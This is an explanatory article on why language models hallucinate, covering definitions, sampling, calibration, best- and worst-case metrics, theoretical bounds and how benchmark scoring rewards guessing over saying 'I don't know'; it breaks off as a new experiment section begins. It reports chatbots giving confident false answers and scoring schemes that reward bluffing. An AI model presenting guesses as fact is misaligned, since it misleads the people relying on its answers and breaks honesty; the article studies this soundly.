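# Why language models still hallucinate, and why a model's best performance does not guarantee its worst

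## What counts as a hallucination, and what best case and worst case mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one word at a time, each time picking a likely next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do "agents", programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. The models sometimes produce plausible but false statements and present them as fact. Researchers call these statements hallucinations, though the term has little to do with the human experience of seeing things that are not there.

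*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports how three chatbots answered in November 2025 when asked what "PGGB" stands for. GPT-5 gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not match. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong. The letters fit the Production Guild of Great Britain, which appears in the article's opening diagram. A model that did not know this could have said so, or asked where the letters came from.

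The certainty of a false answer matters as much as its falsehood. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors. They exclude replies such as "I'm not sure, but maybe" because a reader who sees doubt has a reason to check. The field uses the word inconsistently. Of the 91 papers they reviewed with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 wanted confident error and admitted uncertainty kept apart, and four had done so in their own work. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, use a broader definition that includes logical contradictions.

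### False about the world, or missing from the document

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Researchers working on automatic summaries then used it for any passage that the source document does not support, even if the passage is true. The sense of "false about the world" spread later, as models grew more capable.

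The same sentence can be a hallucination under one of these meanings but not the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, then asked where Holmes lives. It replies that he is a fictional character with no real address, which is true of the world but contradicts the passage. Whether the reply is a hallucination depends on whether the passage or the world has authority. Liu and colleagues want anyone who measures hallucination to state in advance what the reference is, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

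Their example is a news article in which a company called TechCorp reports revenue of $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. A summary claiming that TechCorp beat expectations contradicts its source, which is called an "intrinsic" hallucination. If the summary instead correctly added the year the company was founded, which is not in the article, summarisation researchers would count that as a hallucination too, an "extrinsic" one. Liu and colleagues would mark the claim as unknown and count only claims that the reference makes false. When there is no source document, as when a model names Haruki Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate in literature (it was Jon Fosse), the claim can only be checked against facts about the world.

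The difference matters in practice when a product gives the model documents to work from. The model can then make a true statement that misreports its source, or accurately repeat a source that is wrong, and checking for one of these errors does not catch the other.

### Where an answer comes from

Developers build these models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model adjusts its internal numbers to predict each next word in a huge body of text from the words before it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that none of this text is labeled true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent writing to learn from. It gets spelling and grammar right because they follow patterns, but many hallucinations start with facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday.

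Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers train it further, partly on human judgements of its replies, to follow instructions and sometimes to say "I don't know". How well it learns to say this depends on how they score its replies, and the usual scoring gives more credit for a lucky guess than for admitting ignorance.

Neither stage gives the model one fixed answer to each question. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word. In a process called sampling, the software then draws a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore differ from the third word on and end with quite different answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier paper from Kalai's group, gives an example in which a prompt asked an openly available model for Kalai's birthday, but only if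 it knew the date. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

Operators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, and at zero the software always picks the most probable word. Answers still vary at that setting, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* observes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) attributes most of this variation to batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add up long columns of numbers, and because computers round at each step, a different order can give a slightly different sum. If two words are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the software picks. So a single correct answer is weak evidence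 that the next run will be correct too.

### Abstention and calibration

An abstention is a reply that declines to answer or says that the model does not know. It is a third outcome, alongside right and wrong answers. Accuracy, the main figure for most tests, is the share of all questions the model answers correctly, so an abstention lowers accuracy as much as a mistake does. The error share is the share of all questions the model answers wrongly. Calculating one from the other requires knowing how often the model abstained.

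Lecture notes from MIT (2026) point out that a model that replies "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates. But such a model is useless. A model needs to abstain on the right questions, which requires some measure of how likely each answer is to be right.

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives to its answers match how often those answers are right. Kalai and colleagues explain this with a weather forecaster. She is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she puts the chance of rain at 70%, and if the same holds for every other probability she uses. Likewise, about 80% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are right.

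Confidence can be calibrated without showing which answers are more likely to be right. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures whether confidence is higher on tasks that succeed than on tasks that fail.

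A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate often. Kalai and colleagues give two extreme cases. A model that is always wrong and gives every answer 0% confidence has no calibration error. If it were always right but still gave 0% confidence, it would never hallucinate, yet its calibration error would be the largest possible. The birthday example shows how a calibrated model can hallucinate in ordinary use. A pretrained model with no information about a date may reasonably spread its probability evenly over the whole year. Sampling then picks one of those dates, and the program prints it with no more sign of doubt than it would show for Einstein's birthday.

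### The best of several tries, and all of several tries

Because a model's results vary between runs, its performance can be measured in more than one way. The usual measure is the average success rate on a single try, written as pass@1. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many papers for reporting only this average, too often from one run, and for rarely giving the number of runs. The average may also differ from the success rate on every task it covers. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on a task that makes up three quarters of its work and 80% of the time on the task that makes up the rest. Its average success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%.

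Pass@k, a best-case measure, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), it comes from the paper on Codex, an early code-writing model. It suits code writing because a programmer can run ten candidate programs against a set of tests and keep whichever works. It suits customer service less well, because a passenger whose booking an agent has just cancelled by mistake does not get the best of ten attempts. For such work, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

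Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and all of them succeed with probability

pass^k = p^k.

Suppose p is 0.95 and k is 10. The chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion, so pass@10 is effectively 100%. But pass^10 is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To succeed ten times in a row 95% of the time, the model would need a single-try success rate of about 99.5%.

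In practice p is unknown, so testers estimate pass^k by running the task n times and working out what share of all possible selections of k runs contains no failure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test made of easy questions, uses six runs and sets k to 4. If five of the six runs are correct, 5 of the 15 possible selections of four runs avoid the failed one. The estimate of pass^4 is then one third, while the estimate of pass@4 is 100%.

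For a whole set of tasks, testers have to calculate these figures for each task and then average them, and how the failures are spread across tasks matters a good deal. For example, two agents could both average a 95% success rate, but an erratic one would fail one attempt in twenty on every task, at random, while a steady one would always succeed on 95% of tasks and always fail on the other 5%.

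| | Average | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | 95% | almost 100% | about 60% |
| Steady agent | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Rabanser and colleagues also point out that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. A user who can check each result and try again should prefer the agent that fails at random. Otherwise, the predictable agent is better, especially once the user knows which five tasks not to give it.

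### Worst case over what?

The worst case is the lowest performance over some set, so the term is unclear unless the set is specified. The simplest set is repeated runs of one prompt. The metric pass^k uses this set, but it measures how often all k runs succeed and doesn't measure how bad a failure is.

Best and worst cases can also be taken over different wordings of the same request. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, wrote ten paraphrases of each request, all fluent and equal in meaning, and took the lowest score across the paraphrases and the original. This minimum depends on how many paraphrases are tested, because adding one can lower it but never raise it. Kim and colleagues face a similar problem with the best case. They ask whether any rewording of a question recovers the right answer, and they note that trying more rewordings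 can turn a "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse.

Performance can also vary between users. Yao and colleagues want an agent to behave consistently towards different kinds of people who make the same request, and an average over users can hide whether it does. A 5% failure rate may mean that every user gets a bad answer one time in twenty, or that one user in twenty, perhaps someone who writes in an unusual dialect, gets a bad answer every time. Rabanser and colleagues also vary the agent's surroundings, testing what happens when a tool times out or a database returns its fields in a different order.

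The largest set is all possible inputs, including messages written to make the model fail. No test can cover it. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 strings of a hundred words, and although most are gibberish, the rest are still far too many to test. Sampling can also leave a tiny probability on almost any reply, so over unlimited runs the strict worst case is total failure for practically every model, which is no use to a buyer. It is more useful to look at the tail, the rare and bad end of what a model produces, and ask how rare and how bad those outputs are. Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety score out of their overall average because an average that included it would give a respectable score to an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

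### A price or an oversight

Improving a model's peak performance may make its worst-case behaviour worse, or the poor worst-case behaviour may result from not measuring it. Kelly and colleagues favour the second explanation, arguing that models still fail at elementary tasks because standard tests measure the best a model can do and obscure the worst. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to suspect a trade-off, at least under today's scoring, because a model that abstains when unsure gives up guesses that would have been lucky, and its accuracy drops.

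A model's worst case may lag because improving it lowers the best case, or because developers have neglected it. The arithmetic can't settle which. On a single task, raising the success rate p raises both pass@k and pass^k. The two conflict when the average across tasks is fixed, as with the two imaginary agents, where the one with the better pass@10 has the worse pass^10. But developers can raise the average. If there is a real trade-off, those who work on both the best and worst case will still have to give up some of one to improve the other. If the cause is neglect, measuring the worst case and training for it should improve it without lowering the best case.

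## Facts that appear once in the training data

A model pretrained only on true statements can still produce false ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates this with a made-up sentence saying that a woman called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well. But a program that composes whole sentences like this one will mostly write false ones, because vastly more of the possible sentences about who ate what are false than true.

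Their proof covers text that a model generates without a prompt. In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues extend it to prompts and to replies such as "I don't know". They do this by comparing writing with the easier task of recognising a valid statement.

### Recognising a valid statement

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts, excluding gibberish, into valid texts, V, and errors, E. They then define the "is it valid?" problem, a test in which each item is one text and the task is to label it valid or not. Half of the items come from p, the distribution that supplied the training data, which contains no errors. The other half come from E, with every error equally likely.

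Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. The tester picks a cutoff, labels the texts above it valid and labels the rest errors. The cutoff in the proof is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err be the chance that a text the model generates is an error, and let err_iiv be the share of test items that the cutoff labels wrongly. Theorem 1 states that

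err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model generates texts above the cutoff and how often such texts occur in p.

The proof treats texts above and below the cutoff separately. Above it, the misclassified texts are errors labelled as valid. Each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability greater than 1/|E|, more than twice as much. So these errors add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to its misclassification rate.

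Below the cutoff, the mistakes are valid texts that the cutoff rejects. Valid texts make up half the test, so doubling this part of the misclassification rate gives the share of p that lies below the cutoff. The model's probability of generating a text from below the cutoff equals this share to within δ. At most |V|/|E| of that probability can belong to valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them below the cutoff and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest belongs to errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

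In a small example, the bound nearly equals the actual error rate. Suppose the only plausible texts are 365 sentences, each giving a different birthday for the same person, and the model has no information about the date. It gives each sentence a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so every sentence is rejected, including the true one. The true sentence makes up half the test, so rejecting it makes err_iiv one half. No text lies above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 363/364, and the actual rate is 364/365.

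### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The bound is informative only if δ is small. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x from the training distribution, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to x. Suppose that texts above the cutoff make up 40% of the training distribution but only 30% of what the model generates. Slightly raising the model's probability for all of them by the same factor, then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to one, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss with respect to this factor has magnitude exactly δ. So if δ is not zero, training can still easily reduce the loss, provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

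This is a weak form of calibration. It concerns only how often the model produces certain texts, not any confidence expressed in words.

If the model in the small case always answers "I don't know", and that reply counts as valid, it makes no errors. But if the training text always gives a date, the model puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in that text, so δ is one and the bound falls below zero. The theorem still holds, though it does not limit the model's error rate. A model can avoid errors on facts it cannot learn, but only by departing from the statistics of its training text.

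### Estimating what the model has never seen

The difficulty of the test depends on whether there is a pattern to learn, as there is in spelling. Theorem 3 covers facts without a pattern, which Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a list of candidates, and knowing the answer to one question doesn't help with any other. Birthdays approximately fit this description.

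If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, the model does no better than chance on the test. Suppose the cutoff accepts k of the 365 dates. Training could not have depended on the true date, so we can treat that date as drawn at random after training. The cutoff then rejects the true date with probability 1 − k/365 and accepts a random wrong date with probability k/365. True and false items each make up half the test, so the expected misclassification rate is one half for any k. Doubling this rate, as Theorem 1 requires, gives an error rate close to 100% for these people.

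Nobody can directly count the facts missing from the training data, but it is possible to estimate how often a question concerns one. Alan Turing devised an estimate of this "missing mass", which I. J. Good published in 1953 in a paper on animal species. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 50 of them are the only specimens of their species in the catch. The estimated chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 50/1,000, or 5%, because each of those 50 would have belonged to a new species if it had been caught last.

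For a language model, the count is of questions that the training data answer exactly once. Dividing it by N, the number of training examples, gives the singleton rate, sr. Theorem 3 states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays it is 364.

In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a singleton rate of 20% for birthdays should lead to hallucinations on at least 20% of birthday facts. With 100 million training examples, though, the formula's second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and its third about 1.5, which leaves a lower bound of 18% minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone subtracts about 90 points, so the bound is negative and therefore useless.

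The bound can't be much higher than this. In their supplementary proof, Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer in the training data. On unseen questions it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. In the example its error rate is at most about 20.1%. All its errors concern people whose birthdays it never saw. It is right about the people mentioned once, and their number matters only for estimating how many others are missing. The error rate is therefore an average over people like Einstein, about whom the model is always right, and people absent from its data, whose birthdays it gets wrong 364 times in 365 when it gives a date.

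The same construction shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text does not eliminate hallucinations. A calibrated model learns how often to abstain on a question, but when it answers, it still has to give a date.

More training text may not help much either. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections, the share of items that appear only once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Obituaries and town meeting minutes are full of details that nobody repeats elsewhere. Developers also remove some repetition by deleting duplicate documents before training.

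### How far the bound applies to real models

The bound assumes that people ask about each fact as often as it appears in training, relative to other facts. Users who ask about obscure people more often than the training data mentions them should get more errors. The bound also assumes that a model can't guess facts it hasn't seen, but Kalai and Vempala point out that some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model could learn the habit and guess a lunch it hasn't seen.

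The original bound is sensitive to such assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) examines a variant that assumes only that every unseen claim is equally likely to be true. Its error term grows with the number of training documents, so the bound gives no information when the corpus is large enough. Adding an assumption about how often unseen claims are likely to come up removes the problem.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the theory experimentally and found the predicted connection between hallucination, facts seen once and miscalibration. The size of the effect varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The singleton rate is therefore better for predicting which kinds of fact models are likely to get wrong than the percentage of answers that will be wrong.

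### Errors on facts that are not rare

Models also fail where there is a pattern to learn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and that other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The right answer is 1. The model receives text in chunks called tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, and has no direct access to the letters inside them. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

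Kalai and colleagues attribute letter-counting errors to a poor model, a case Theorem 1 also covers. If no model of a given type can pass the "is it valid?" test at any cutoff, every model of that type must generate errors. Their clearest example is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it predicts the next word from "out of" alone. If the choice is between "her mind" and "his mind", and both openings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. More data would not help, but a model that uses the whole sentence does not have this problem.

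Models became notorious for inventing references to books and articles, which is harder to explain. Few references should appear only once in a large corpus, because authors list their work on personal web pages and CVs, publishers index it and other authors cite it. The singleton bound is therefore close to zero. The theorem sets only a minimum rate of hallucination, so a higher rate is consistent with it, but the cause must lie elsewhere. A database built from the same training data would do better, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that models have limited capacity, since they have to store a great deal besides titles.

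### When memory runs short

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer an explanation for why limited capacity might make a model invent facts as well as forget them. They assume a closed world, in which a model sees n random facts during training and every other plausible claim counts as false. Training includes every true claim, so a model with enough memory would make no mistakes. Given a claim, the model returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that the claim is one of the n facts.

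Their theorem gives the least memory that achieves a chosen level of error, in the limit where facts are a vanishing share of all plausible claims. The cost per fact, in bits, is

KL(μ_K‖μ_N)

where μ_K is the distribution of confidence scores on facts and μ_N the distribution on false claims. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The better the model separates facts from false claims, the more memory it needs. Theorems of this kind, which relate storage to error, are called rate-distortion theorems.

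The simplest case is a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that accepts every item stored in it and wrongly accepts a share ε of everything else. Here the formula reduces to log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. Limiting wrong acceptances to 1% of false claims takes about 6.6 bits per fact, and limiting them to 0.1% takes about 10. Each halving of the error rate requires one more bit per fact, and in this limit no finite amount of memory brings the rate to zero.

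Guo and Li analyze a model that has to give probabilities but is short of memory. They prove that its best strategy under logarithmic loss, which is closely related to the loss in pretraining, is to give high confidence to all the facts and no confidence to most false claims, but to give the remaining false claims exactly the same confidence as the facts. This uses the memory better than being slightly unsure of everything. In experiments, small models trained on random strings showed the same tendency, as did larger pretrained models given further training on made-up identifiers and real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books.

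This fits the puzzle about references but does not settle it. Guo and Li argue that even a model with billions of internal numbers can lack space for such facts, because training discourages pure memorisation and gives space first to grammar and reasoning, which lower the loss more. Their theorem concerns facts with no pattern at all, whereas titles have some pattern. It also describes the best possible use of memory, which a trained model may not achieve.

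### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from language models, whatever their design or training data. They treat a model as a computable function (one that a program can calculate) and assume that every prompt has exactly one right output. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one prompt wrong.

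The proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It numbers the models 0, 1, 2 and so on, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and numbers the possible prompts the same way. It then defines the right answer to prompt 0 as something other than what model 0 outputs, the right answer to prompt 1 as something other than what model 1 outputs, and so on, so that every model is wrong at least once. To make each model wrong infinitely often, it defines the right answer to prompt 5 as something that none of models 0 to 5 outputs, and follows the same pattern for every other prompt. Model 3 is then wrong on every prompt from number 3 onwards.

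The proof's weak point is that it constructs the right answers from the models' own mistakes, and nothing in it implies that facts such as birthdays or case law behave like that. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the argument and says explicitly that it requires a truth that can be defined outside the set of models.

Infinitely many mistakes may also matter very little. A model that failed on every prompt longer than a billion words would fail on infinitely many prompts, and no user would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the impossibility result and proves a stronger form, in which every model fails on the same ground truth. But as its title indicates, the probability of meeting one of these failures can still be negligible. Diagonalization concerns the worst case over all possible inputs and does not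 measure how often a model will be wrong in use.

Xu and colleagues concede that their main theorem does not apply to a model that consults a database or other outside source, because the model then gets information about the truth from something other than training examples. They also concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but reply that a useful model must eventually answer something it has not seen. Some tasks are beyond any practical model, such as listing all of the more than a quadrillion 50-letter strings that use only A and B, but a model can decline to produce the list.

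### Covering every truth without adding a falsehood

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) considers programs that must produce a full range of valid output as well as avoid errors. It defines a language as an infinite set of valid strings. A program sees random examples from this set and has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, but is not told which is the true one. The program is consistent if it eventually stops producing invalid strings as it sees more examples. It has breadth if it can eventually produce every valid string it has not yet seen.

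A simple example shows the conflict between avoiding invalid outputs and covering all the valid ones. Suppose the valid outputs are either all whole numbers, positive and negative, or all whole numbers from some unknown lower limit upwards. The lowest example a program has seen is −1,000. If it prints −1,001, it may go below the limit. But if it never prints anything below −1,000, it will always leave out valid numbers if there is no limit. Printing only new positive numbers is safe, but leaves out half of the numbers that may be valid.

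Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this conflict between consistency and breadth is general. If examples alone cannot reliably identify the true language, as is the case for most interesting collections of candidates, no program that writes one token at a time can achieve both. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that consistency alone is always possible.

A program hallucinates if it gives any invalid string a probability above zero, and it has breadth only if it covers every valid string. The impossibility remains even if the program may omit a finite number of valid strings, at least for programs whose output eventually settles. With labelled examples of invalid strings, however, a program can avoid hallucination and achieve breadth for any countable list of candidates. Human feedback in post-training can supply such examples by marking replies as wrong, and Kalavasis and colleagues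 see this as a reason to expect that it can reduce hallucination without narrowing what a model can say.

### What a model gives up by abstaining

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* counters the claim that hallucination is inevitable with the example of a simple machine made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. The machine can answer questions in its database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and arithmetic problems, such as the sum of 3 and 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates as long as the database is correct. On this view, hallucination is inevitable only for a pretrained model that matches the statistics of its text.

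The machine's main drawback is that it can't write a letter, summarise a report or answer a question its builders did not foresee. A language model that abstains only when it lacks the facts would be far more useful, but it would still lose calibration in the sense of δ. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 offer some evidence of this loss. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred replies. Kalai and Vempala consider this consistent with their theory, though choosing among four options is a different task from generating text.

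How much accuracy a model loses by abstaining depends on how often its guesses would have been right. In the birthday example, guesses on the unseen 20% are right one time in 365, so abstaining on all of them would lower accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points and prevent nearly all the errors. When a model has partial information and its guesses are right 40% of the time, abstaining lowers accuracy much more, and the usual test scoring then discourages it.

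All this assumes that the model can tell which facts it has learned. Guo and Li allow abstention from the start, and their theorem describes the trade-off between abstention and hallucination when memory is limited. The filter with 6.6 bits per fact recalls every fact and wrongly accepts one false claim in 100. If it may refuse half of the facts it was given, the same memory can reduce wrong acceptances to one in 40,000. When the memory is fixed and fully used, reducing hallucinations requires refusing more questions that the model could have answered. More memory for the facts, or a source outside the model, would ease that trade-off.

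## A guessing model and a cautious model on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built the test. For each question, two people had to arrive at the same answer independently, and at least one of four replies from OpenAI's own models had to be wrong. The test is therefore harder than most questions people ask a chatbot. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

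OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two small models, o4-mini and its successor GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA without web access. o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, 24% against 22%, but it also answered 75% of the questions wrongly, against 26% for GPT-5-mini. When Kalai and colleagues later reran both models for their *Nature* article, the figures changed somewhat but the models' order stayed the same.

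| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, OpenAI's 2025 figures | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's 2025 figures | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, *Nature* rerun | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, *Nature* rerun | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong in the rerun. When GPT-5-mini answered, it was right 43% of the time, about twice as often as o4-mini.

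### What right-or-wrong scoring rewards

Under accuracy scoring, an answer with a chance p of being right scores p points on average and an abstention scores zero, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that, whatever the model believes about the answer, some guess has a higher average score than abstaining. Their proof assumes only a finite list of plausible answers that includes a correct one, so at least one answer on the list must have some chance of being right. They call guessing a dominant strategy because it never scores less than abstaining and sometimes scores more.

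They also measured how much accuracy GPT-5-mini lost by not guessing. When they added an instruction to always make a best guess, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed much the same, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. With the same instruction, o4-mini's accuracy was 20.2%, slightly below GPT-5-mini's, so o4-mini's original lead came from guessing more often.

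Wei and colleagues did not intend accuracy to be the main figure for SimpleQA. They combined it with the share of attempted questions that a model gets right, using a type of average called an F-score. For N questions, of which a model attempts A and gets C right, the formula simplifies to

F = 2C/(N + A)

One more guess adds 1 to A and, on average, p to C, which raises F whenever p is greater than F/2. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, had an F-score of 38.4%, so it could gain from any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right. A model with a lower F-score could gain from even less likely guesses. Wei and colleagues credit Adam Kalai with pointing out this kind of loophole, and they suggest closing it by deducting a fixed amount for each wrong answer.

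### The penalty and the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with a chance p of being right then earns, on average,

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L, so answering pays only when p exceeds

t = L/(1 + L)

The penalty L therefore sets a confidence threshold t. The last column below gives the average score for an answer with an 80% chance of being right.

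| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

A small penalty for wrong answers reverses the ranking of the two OpenAI models. On the rerun's figures, GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini once the penalty reaches about a twelfth of a point. At L = 1, GPT-5-mini scores about −5 per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score zero and beat both. A negative score always means that a model's accuracy on the questions it attempted is below t.

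*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) traces this idea to C. K. Chow, who allowed a machine to decline to classify uncertain cases in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition. Chow's approach assigns a penalty to each mistake and a smaller one to each refusal, and minimises the expected total. In the scoring above, a mistake scores 1 + L points less than a right answer, and an abstention scores 1 point less. Abstaining therefore has the lower expected penalty when the chance of being wrong is greater than 1/(1 + L), which gives the same threshold.

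Testers usually applied such penalties after the model had answered, so it could not take them into account. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", in which the question includes the scoring rule. For L = 1, the prompt might add that a correct answer gets 1 point and an incorrect one −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) includes a version for school mathematics problems with a penalty of 100 points, which raises the threshold to 99%.

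The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank the outcomes, putting a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Stating the penalty in the question avoids having to agree on one number for every use.

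An open rubric can also give partial credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. The incentives are the same if a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. When t is 0.75, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues used this form in their main experiment because they considered it easier to understand.

### How popular tests score "I don't know"

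Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. On SWE-bench, where models fix faults in real software, a wrong fix and an admission of failure both score zero.

The partial exception is WildBench, in which a model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. The model is instructed to give a 3 or 4 to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some problems, such as hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues conclude that an honest "I don't know" could score below a reply with invented facts.

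The ten are not a random sample, and some less prominent tests reward abstention. The Bias Benchmark for QA, for example, includes a question about a Christian and a Muslim who both fled the scene of a bombing. When asked who planted the bomb, the correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. But Kalai and colleagues argue that adding specialised tests will do little while developers choose between models mainly by accuracy. Accuracy is often the headline figure even for SimpleQA, and they cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

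The survey establishes what the tests reward, but it is weaker evidence that the tests make models guess, because developers facing the same tests have made very different choices. In results published by Wei and colleagues in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini abstained on 0.9% of SimpleQA questions and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku on 75.3%. GPT-4o-mini had the higher accuracy, 8.6% against 5.1%, but it answered 90.5% of the questions wrongly, against 19.6% for Claude 3 Haiku. Ranking models by accuracy puts cautious ones at a disadvantage, yet Anthropic still released a cautious model and OpenAI replaced o4-mini with one.

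### Comparing two answers before replying

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether the choice of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple way of reducing hallucinations. They ran all of SimpleQA on four leading models of 2025: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. (OpenAI's instructions for repeating the experiment, *Reproducing the experiments*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.)

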